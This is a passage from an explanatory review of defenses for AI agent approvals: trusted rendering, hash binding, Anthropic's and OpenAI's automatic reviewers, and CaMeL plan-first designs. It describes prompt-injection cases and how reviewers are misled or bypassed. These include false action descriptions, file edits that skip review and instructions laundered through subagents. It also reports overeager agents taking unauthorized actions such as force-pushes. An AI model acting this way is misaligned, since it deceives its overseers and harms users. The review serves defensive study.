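The prototype is about 500 lines of Python. Weng first tested it on the 22 attack cases that an approver trusting the agent's account had accepted. Of these, 11 were standard and 11 were designed to be harder to analyze. The prototype caught all 22, explaining the danger in 17 and marking the other 5 as uninspectable or high-risk. It let 10 harmless tasks run without an approval request and refused all 3 attempts to swap the action after approval.

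This is weak evidence, because the same person wrote the analyzer and the test cases. Weng says so, and adds that an earlier version also missed nothing in its own test set but let common abuses of trusted tools through.

The more informative tests used two collections that other people had compiled. GTFOBins is a community catalog of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or move data off a machine. It yielded 1,330 commands involving 478 programs. The other collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use covering 6,503 tools.

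| What the prototype did | Command abuses (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user and named a danger | 30.5% | About 8.9% |
| Asked the user and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command run without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but in two-thirds of those cases it could show the user only a message that the command couldn't be interpreted. It showed the same message for nearly nine in ten ordinary commands.

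"Uninspectable" was more common among ordinary commands than among abuses, so the label would multiply the odds of harm by about 0.7 (59.5 ÷ 87.0), while a named danger would multiply them by about 3.4. These ratios are rough, because the collections cover different tools and the ordinary one includes thousands that few people use. Still, a user who sees "uninspectable" on most requests has little reason to take it as a warning, and will probably learn to click past it.

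### Why one list causes both errors

The prototype has a list of trusted tools whose commands can run without an approval request if the analyzer finds nothing dangerous in them. All 133 abuses that ran without a request used a trusted tool. Among the ordinary commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on the list.

Adding a tool to the list lets its ordinary commands run without a request, but it also lets any abuses of the tool run unnoticed. A longer list therefore never leads to more requests or fewer unnoticed abuses. Adding a pager, which displays long text one screen at a time, would remove many requests because developers use pagers constantly. It would also let some abuses through, because some pagers can be made to start other programs.

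The solution is to lower *m* by teaching the analyzer more about what a tool can do. Weng added rules about writing to sensitive locations and reading credentials, and had the analyzer look inside nested shell commands. Silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng describes this approach as a treadmill and expects the remaining cases to need a different kind of analysis, such as observing what a program does while it runs.

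The 10.0% figure is the share of abuses that passed silently, not the chance that an attack would succeed. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 were writes to scratch directories, 19 were writes to project files that become dangerous only if something uses them later, and 8 were harmless operations such as creating a folder. In the other 21, or 1.6% of all the abuses, something like a pager or editor did more than it appeared to. But an attacker who knows the trust list, as the threat model assumes, would choose from the abuses that pass, and needs only one that achieves the attack's goal.

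The 87.0% figure could also be misleading because the collection includes obscure tools and doesn't weight tools by how often people use them. A developer who mostly runs the same dozen programs would see far fewer unexplained requests if the list covered them. But agents often chain several programs in one command, and a single unlisted program would presumably make the whole command uninspectable. Running the prototype on the commands a real agent issues during a working day would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this. Nobody seems to have repeated either of these tests independently, either.

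### What the prototype leaves out

The prototype doesn't intercept commands on a real computer or display anything on a protected channel. Weng assumes that an operating-system sandbox would stop the agent from bypassing the mediator. If the agent could bypass it, an attacker could skip both the truthful description and the hash check. Weng considers the trusted path strongest on a separate channel outside the agent's reach and weakest in a terminal on a shared machine, and many people use coding agents in terminals.

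The tests also used a program in place of a real agent. It simulated a compromised agent by pairing harmless descriptions with harmful actions. The analysis took 0.056 milliseconds on average, but this excludes the missing parts, which would cause most of the delay.

### A version for web browsers

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) criticized Weng's work for assuming the trusted path, testing no live agents and asking users too often. They built a version for agents that operate a web browser. When the agent is about to submit a form, the software ignores the button's label and reads the form's destination, recipient and amount. It shows these on a card in the browser's own frame, where web pages can't draw, with refusal as the default choice. As the form is sent, the software checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved.

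The tests used 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary request that took its description from the button's label, and 0% with the card. Agents completed 80% of the legitimate tasks with no approval step and 78% with the card.

The test used a simulated user instead of people, and it refused every action that the card marked as elevated risk. The software applied that mark if the user had never mentioned the recipient or amount, or had only asked for information. The 0% therefore shows that the software stopped every attack in the set, but not that a person would have refused them. The software also never wrongly blocked a legitimate task, but those tasks used ordinary forms on the same site or details the user had supplied. A user who asks an agent to "pay the plumber" without giving an account number would get a warning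 about a legitimate payment. The paper says in one place that the test set has 24 scenarios and in another that it has 10, so its figures need some caution.

Unlike Weng's design, Irshad and colleagues' software compares the action with the user's own instructions, which gives the user some evidence about the agent's reason. In the settings-file example, it would show that the user had never mentioned the outside address. This doesn't prove that the address is hostile, because an honest agent also uses services that the user didn't name, but a compromised agent can't change the finding by writing a persuasive explanation.

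Forms also avoid much of Weng's trade-off, because their fields have recognizable meanings. The trust list exists because a shell command can do almost anything.

### A version with a separate device

Kodathala and colleagues built a system that shows approval requests on the user's phone. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine. The gateway converts the call into a standard record and creates the approval card from it. If the user approves, a passkey (a secret key stored on the phone) signs a code that depends on the record's hash. The gateway then runs the stored record. If the agent resubmits the call with different inputs, nothing runs.

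The researchers built several versions of the gateway, each without particular protections, to measure what each one contributes. Four kinds of attack took place after the user's approval, for example by replacing the inputs or using an approval twice. All four always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, and none succeeded against the full system. The researchers say they expected this, since tying an approval to a particular action leaves no opportunity for these attacks.

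Trusted rendering greatly reduced successful attacks, but only when the approver did not rely on the agent's explanation or could not see it. In one test, the agent described the user's real task while requesting the attacker's action. The approver was a program that compared what it was shown with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when it saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw the trusted card. The card also displayed the agent's explanation in a box labeled untrusted. Another simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they were visible, and 54% of attacks succeeded against it whether it saw the agent's description or the trusted card. Removing the box from the card lowered that rate to 5%.

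This is a problem for Weng's plan to keep the agent's words on screen with a label. A person who relies on the agent's explanation out of habit might read the box and skip the facts above it. But when 15 language models acted as approvers, removing the box changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. How hurried people would behave is unknown. The researchers' own design keeps the box collapsed until the user opens it, so the agent's explanation is still available for spotting honest mistakes, which a trusted renderer can miss.

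The same models also caught many more attacks when they saw the card. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the card.

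The card also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 16%. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, since 88 of the 103 cited placeholder text that the card showed in place of a real message. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. Users may also object to real details if a card shows parts of an action that they don't normally see.

The separate phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same results in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But no experiment gave the attacker control of that computer's screen, so the comparisons couldn't have shown the benefit of a separate phone. The phone also offers less protection than a hardware wallet, because a passkey signs a code without displaying what it stands for, and the user depends on a web page from the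 gateway to show the right card.

A formal analysis identified what the system depends on. The researchers used Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols against every attack its model allows, and it confirmed the main properties under three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the card.
- Only the phone's owner can register its first passkey.
- The page shows the card that matches what the phone signs.

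Dropping any one of the assumptions let Tamarin find an attack. The software can enforce the passkey rule but can't ensure that a person reads the right part of the card.

Other software already has some of these protections. Kodathala and colleagues tested approval features in toolkits for building agents. They could measure binding in eight toolkits. It held in three and partly held in one, while the other four let another party change what ran after approval. Microsoft's published design for approvals refused actions that had changed. None of the toolkits included a trusted renderer, so developers have to build their own. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

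### When the approved command does something else

Binding guarantees that the approved command is the one that runs. It doesn't guarantee that the command will do what the user expects.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested this in Claude Code without any attacker. The user had approved one exact command, which saves changes to a project's history. The project also contained a hook, a script that the version-control software runs before each save, and this hook added every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the approved command also saved a scratch file that the user hadn't meant to include. Wang set up the project to make this possible, so the rate doesn't show how often it happens in practice. The command that ran was exactly the one the user had approved, so its hash would have matched too.

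Wang also built a token that ties an approval to the tool, its inputs, the session and the agent. It blocked attempts to use one agent's approval for another, but made a difference in only 1 of the 20 runs with the hook. The draft is early and covers a single harness, but the reason for the failure is general. Every recorded detail of the command stayed the same, and only its effect changed.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes a related problem called stale consent. An approved call can have a different effect later if, for example, a database query matches different rows or a shorthand name stands for something else. The paper proposes tying approval to the effect and doing a dry run of risky actions first. This would also help with symbolic links, where the harness showed one file name and wrote to another file. However, a dry run can't show how an outside server will use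 the settings file once it arrives.

A truthful description of one action can also leave out the history that makes it harmful. In the invoice scenario from Hossain and colleagues, the harm came from data the agent had copied into the file earlier. Weng's prototype tracks where files come from, but mainly to judge whether running them is safe. Hossain's software records what went into each file and compares the result with the user's original restrictions.

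In tests without people, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the number of harmful actions that ran fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Like Weng's mediator, the software has a separate verdict for cases it can't judge, which leads to the same trade-off. When the researchers removed part of the record and the software blocked everything it couldn't judge, completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.3% with the full record to 76.7%.

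### Whether people understand a truthful description

Weng compares the design to a hardware wallet, which guarantees that the display is faithful but not that the owner understands it. The prototype's tests measured whether it produced the right warning and did not involve people reading the warnings.

Hossain and colleagues did measure how well their volunteers understood requests, although with a different interface. Comprehension was 57.1% with a short description and 67.9% when the request also gave the exact inputs. Adding a full log and the user's original instructions raised it to 76.7%, and adding a single statement of the combined consequence raised it to 81.7%. The last gain is uncertain, with a credible interval from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 14.8.

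Volunteers who saw the exact inputs, the part of a request that can't misstate the call, still got about a third of the comprehension questions wrong. They were judging emails, shared documents and purchases, which are easier to follow than shell commands. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

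## Automatic reviewers that are not shown the explanation

Even a truthful description helps only if the user reads it, and people read less carefully as requests pile up. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let users hand approval decisions to an automatic reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the reviewer's block rate stayed the same.

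An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but an agent's explanation could mislead it much as it misleads a person. Anthropic removes the explanation before its reviewer reads the request. OpenAI leaves the explanation in and tells its reviewer to treat it as untrusted evidence.

### Which actions reach Anthropic's reviewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code first applies any rules for refusing particular actions or asking about them. Most other actions fall into three tiers.

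| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user's narrow allow rules cover | They run without review |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | They run without review |
| 3 | Shell commands, web fetches, connected tools, starting other agents, and changes outside the project folder | The reviewer allows or blocks them |

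Many users have written broad rules for convenience, such as one that allows every Python command. Those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer, so Claude Code ignores them in auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from review because reviewing them would slow routine coding and people can check them later through version control.

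The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. This saves compute because the model reasons at length about only a few actions. However, the second stage can only overturn a block, so it never catches a harmful action that the first stage let through.

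When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the executable inputs of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's chat messages, its one-line descriptions, and the results of its tool calls. In the settings-file example, the reviewer would read the user's request to fix a bug and a command that uploads `.env` to an outside address. It would not read "Validate project configuration" or the file with the planted instruction. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't need to read that file, because the upload goes against the user's request, whatever prompted it.

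Anthropic removes the agent's words from what the reviewer sees so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to the agent's context if something looks like an injection.

The reviewer is instructed to judge what a command would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents, which it saw in the input to an earlier tool call. A script that was already in the project is harder to judge. The agent may have read it, but the reviewer can't see the contents because it never gets tool results. The reviewer would then learn as little from the command `python3 setup.py` as a person would.

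Anthropic tried two other combinations of inputs:

- **Adding the agent's messages and the tool results:** the reviewer performed worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions.
- **Removing the user's messages:** the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the design than it may seem. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores, and it added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the drop. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the decision, but only the second reason involves persuasion. The test also used overeager actions, not attacks, so it didn't measure what happens when an attacker dictates the explanation.

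### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions and reported the results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
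| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would cut wrong blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions.

The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and those could also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

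In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history, and the reviewer accepted the vague request as permission. Anthropic has tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

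An overeager agent might have justified the same action by writing "you approved this". Hiding that sentence from the reviewer doesn't prevent the error if the reviewer can misread the user's own words as approval.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who carefully read every request.

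### Judging without knowing where things came from

Without tool results, the reviewer can't trace where a job's name came from or see who owns the job. The right decision often depends on the owner in tasks such as canceling "my job".

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks of this kind. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services, or remove stored files. Fixed rules determined which items each request authorized the agent to change, and the environment also contained similar items that it had to leave alone. No attacker was involved. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something.

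| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits show a gap in the three-tier design, because edits inside the project skip the reviewer. When an agent couldn't find the usual program for a task, it often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored items, which had the same effect as running the program. The agents used whichever tool was available and weren't trying to evade review.

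Even among the actions it examined, the reviewer allowed most of the unauthorized ones. Across all actions, auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorized ones when the user had named a single item and 77.6% when the user had referred to a wide group. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer reacts to the size of an operation and doesn't check whether each item belongs to the user. The mix of tasks also differed between the two kinds of request, so they treat this result as exploratory.

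These rates are much worse than Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues say the two aren't comparable. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while the benchmark deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items next to each other. The benchmark also used simulated programs and one run per request. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. When the agent retried a blocked command in pieces, each piece counted as another wrong block, which inflated the 31.9%.

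The benchmark didn't include a reviewer that could read tool results, so it doesn't show that reading them would help. In Anthropic's comparison, adding both tool results and the agent's messages made the reviewer worse. There may be no good choice between showing and withholding tool results, because they contain facts the reviewer needs but an attacker can also use them to manipulate it.

Anthropic has since found another way to give the reviewer some of these facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness gives the reviewer the current state of the repository. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the reviewer receives the destination's status (public, private, or trusted). This is close to what a trusted renderer does, because the facts come from software that the agent doesn't control.

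### When an agent's instruction looks like the user's

Hiding the agent's text works only if the harness can identify which text the agent wrote. This is harder when a main agent delegates part of the task to a second agent, called a subagent. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions, which take the place of the user's message in the subagent's session.

Suppose the compromised agent in the settings-file example tells a subagent to upload `.env` for validation. A reviewer watching only the subagent would see the upload and what looks like a user's request for it. Claude Code would normally strip out the agent's false reason, but here the reviewer would see it as part of that request.

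Anthropic therefore has the reviewer run checks both before and after a subagent does its work. When the main agent delegates the task, the reviewer can still compare the instructions with what the user wrote. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines everything the subagent did, because planted text could have compromised it while it worked. If this check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a security warning attached. Current versions of Claude Code also review the messages that agents send each other.

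The check at delegation can't exclude all of the agent's prose. An agent starts a subagent with a tool call whose main input is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the reviewer has to read them because they are the action under review.

*Ajar* (2026), a study comparing defenses for agents, gives some idea of how much the reviewer relies on the user's words. The researchers instructed Claude Code to propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed each one. They first put the instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user writes anything. When they put the same instructions in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call.

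That is mostly the intended behavior, since a reviewer that refused what users asked for would be useless. But text in the user's position doesn't always come from the user. In the internal exercise at Anthropic described earlier, an employee pasted in a prompt that an attacker would have written, and a reviewer would have treated it as the employee's own request. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that auto mode should never approve even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

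### What OpenAI's reviewer reads

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as changing the reviewer but not the sandbox or the approval policy. The reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise go to a person, such as a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, a blocked network request, or an edit outside the permitted folders.

The two reviewers receive quite different material.

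| Material | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Executable inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible chat messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's description or justification | No | Yes, for shell commands |
| Results of earlier tool calls | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

OpenAI's reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks, although OpenAI says that it rarely does.

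According to the documentation, the reviewer receives "the exact approval request". The documentation doesn't mention the justification by name, but in the code the request includes it. The first version of the reviewer was change 13692 in OpenAI's Codex repository, and a fork (an independently maintained copy) called *Agent IDE* preserves it. On 9 March 2026, two days after that version, Cunningham made change 13897, which altered where the justification appears. Two public copies of the repository contain this change under the same identifier, f23fcd6ced.

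When the sandbox blocks a command and the agent asks to run it again outside the sandbox, Codex gives the reviewer context about why a retry is necessary. Before the change, that context could include the agent's justification as raw text. Cunningham limited it to real reasons from the sandbox or the network controls. The justification stayed in a labeled field in the structured record of the action.

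The reviewer still reads the agent's sentence, but no longer where the reviewer could mistake it for the harness's account of what went wrong. The records for network requests, file edits, and calls to connected tools have no justification field, so for those actions the agent's words can reach the reviewer only through the chat messages.

### OpenAI's figures and warnings

The automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI employees had approved in March 2026. When actions that stayed inside the sandbox are included, 99.93% of actions went ahead. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with the reviewer than with manual approval.

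The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets, or upload data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% if the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. On a hard benchmark of harmful sessions, it would have refused at least one action in 96.1%. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases these tests contained.

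Anthropic's reviewer scored lower than OpenAI's, catching 83% of overeager actions and 94.3% of attempts to send data out. These figures can't show whether it is better to hide the explanation or to show it, because each company wrote its own tests, and Anthropic's overeager actions were real while OpenAI's were synthetic.

Researchers have misled automatic reviewers into approving commands they should have refused. OpenAI reports that this has happened to its own product, Auto-review, and says it doesn't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. It also warns that Auto-review is no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because that model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic similarly says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

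### Tests with attackers

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it the extra facts about repositories and data. Apollo then tested it on other attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate in ordinary use could be different.

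Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode and Auto-review on the same prompt injections. It ran 72 scenarios 10 times each against several models.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Zero successful attacks is an impressive result, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's reviewer. The 0.09% is about 2 successful attacks in 2,160, so the Claude models had already resisted almost every attack before the reviewer had anything to block. The 10 runs of each scenario also aren't independent tests. If they tended to have the same outcome, a true success rate of about 4% would still be compatible with no successes in 72 scenarios.

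The Codex figures show a larger effect, but not all of it comes from the reviewer, because Auto-review also keeps the agent in a sandbox and the comparison run had no sandbox. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, and the attacks were optimized against an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may be out of date. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

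### What hiding the explanation prevents

Hiding the explanation from the reviewer stops an agent from winning approval with a false description or a false reason. An attacker who has the agent describe an upload as "Validate project configuration" gains nothing, because the reviewer judges the upload without seeing that description. The reviewer also loses little by not seeing the explanation during an attack, because a compromised agent's reassurance is almost no evidence that the action is safe.

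A reviewer that is not shown the explanation loses more when the agent is honest, because an honest explanation can reveal the agent's mistake. Anthropic's reviewer therefore lacks some information that could help it catch honest mistakes, which are among its main targets. OpenAI's reviewer can use the agent's explanation, but a false one could mislead it.

Neither company has published a test that changes only whether the reviewer sees the explanation, so it is unknown how much protection hiding it provides. The closest evidence is an experiment by Kodathala and colleagues that used language models as approvers. Once trusted software had described the action, hiding the agent's words made almost no difference. Giving a reviewer accurate facts may therefore matter more than hiding misleading statements. The result may not apply to the companies' products, because the experiment didn't use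 their reviewers and its attacks were fairly simple.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a reviewer that gets more facts without relying on the agent. The command runs before the reviewer decides, and the reviewer reads a report of the observed effects along with the user's task, the raw command, and the session's history. If it approves, the system keeps the resulting state. The reviewer is told to treat all of this as evidence and never as instructions. It is also told that seeing no network connection doesn't prove a command is safe, since the command may have set something up to run later.

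After repeated blocks by the automatic reviewer, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the next request goes to a person with the agent's description attached. The person therefore sees the explanation that the reviewer was not shown, in a session where the repeated blocks make it more likely than usual that the agent is compromised.

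## Explanations written by a separate component

When an automatic reviewer hands a request back to a person, that person still has to work out why the agent wants to take the action. A trusted renderer can show that a command sends `.env` to an outside address, but not what the upload is for. So far, only the agent has supplied that explanation, but three other arrangements could replace or check it.

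| Design | What the component reads | What the person gets | Gain | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written before reading | The user's request and the list of tools | Planned steps with reasons | Planted text can't add a step or rewrite a reason | Planted text can still change the values the steps use |
| Second model | The command alone | A description of the command | It never sees the planted story in the agent's context | Text inside the command can mislead it, and it doesn't know the purpose |
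| Consistency check | The agent's description and the command | A warning if they disagree | It can catch a false description | It accepts a false reason |

### A plan written before the agent reads anything

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the assistant writes a plan to read it and email the result to John Doe's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry arrives too late to add a step or change the recipient, though it can rewrite the body of the email.

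If the assistant writes its reasons along with the plan, they get the same protection as the plan. For example, an attacker can't use a calendar entry to insert "Send the schedule to John Doe, as you asked", because the assistant writes that explanation before it opens the calendar. The explanation may still be wrong if the assistant misunderstood the user.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that explicitly extracting an agent's steps and data flows could make human checks more effective, but nobody seems to have tested this with people. Weng points out that defenses of this kind control what the agent does with data and do not change the approval request.

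### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading system of this kind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program that does the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
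3. If the program has to make sense of untrusted text, for example to find an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable. The planning model never sees what the variable contains.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against security policies. A policy might forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

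The policies work because the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable; it can't send instructions back to the planner.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among several specialized agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They left CaMeL's policies off, so the results show the effect of separating planning from reading alone.

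| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on the older models, but GPT-5.5 resisted them all without it. The researchers caution that this may be due more to weak attacks in the benchmark than to GPT-5.5's robustness, since attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every frontier model in large tests.

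The drop in task success is easier to see. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Success falls further with the policies on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which it completed 32 of 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that it finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

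Some of these tasks fail because they need untrusted data to reach a sensitive tool. For example, a strict policy forbids an agent from sending a friend $50 using payment details it found on a website, even if the user asked it to. Garby and colleagues report that the developers of TypeGuard, a similar system, suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. This brings back the approval request when an attacker may control the payment details.

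### A true reason with an attacker's values

Garby and colleagues sorted 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so planning first was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the steps the attacker needed.

One banking task tells the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent could accurately describe its plan as "Read the file, then pay as it instructs" and truthfully give its reason as "You asked me to pay this," but the money would still go to the attacker. Garby and colleagues built an agent that checks data flows but lets the planner exempt some data in advance. Two attacks succeeded in its 1,296 attacked runs, both on this task.

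Attacks like this rarely succeeded in these tests. With CaMeL's policies off, they succeeded in 3 of 141 runs of the 47 combinations on one model and in none on another. But when one does succeed, a reason that nobody has tampered with makes the request look more trustworthy.

A planner can also let a file decide what the agent does. One task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file asked for, and without the policies, two attacks succeeded. A user who read an honest explanation of that plan still wouldn't know what was going to run.

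Exactly what the user approves therefore matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two kinds of approval for an agent that answers Alice's email. Under the first, her approval of a reply permits the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. A planted email makes the model send her private data first, which uses up the approval, so her reply never goes out. Under the second, she approves the exact contents, and the injected message goes through only if it is identical to her reply. Dongol used a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) to prove that the attacker then learns nothing extra from the messages. An attacker who can also time them could learn whether the private data matched the reply.

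An approval request can take its reason from the plan, but it has to take the recipient, amount or file from the call itself, just before the call runs.

### Where planning first breaks down

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when one agent delegates to another. They asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction, and the main agent sent the summary, with the instruction in it, in a message to a notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planner wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

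That planner would have given any reason before it read a tool result, but the planted text had already reached it. The researchers fixed this by sending data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. No attacks succeeded after that, and the change lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

Plans can also be too long to serve as explanations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL's programs averaged about 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo. Programs from a version adapted for agents that operate a whole computer averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and about 40 branch points. Planted text can't add a new branch, but it can influence which one runs. A user would need a summary of such a plan, which the planner could write before anything runs.

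The biggest obstacle for coding agents is that much of their work can't be planned in advance. Nobody knows how to fix a bug before reading the code, and the planted text is in the project's files. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent lets it see third-party code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without documentation or examples.

In the settings-file case, a planner that had read only the user's request could write little more than "Find the cause, edit the code, run the tests". That plan is still useful because a strict harness would block the upload for not being in it. A looser harness could ask the user to approve the upload, with a notice that it isn't in the plan, and nothing the agent wrote could change that notice. But legitimate debugging often leads to unplanned steps, so many harmless requests would carry the same notice.

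### A second model that sees only the command

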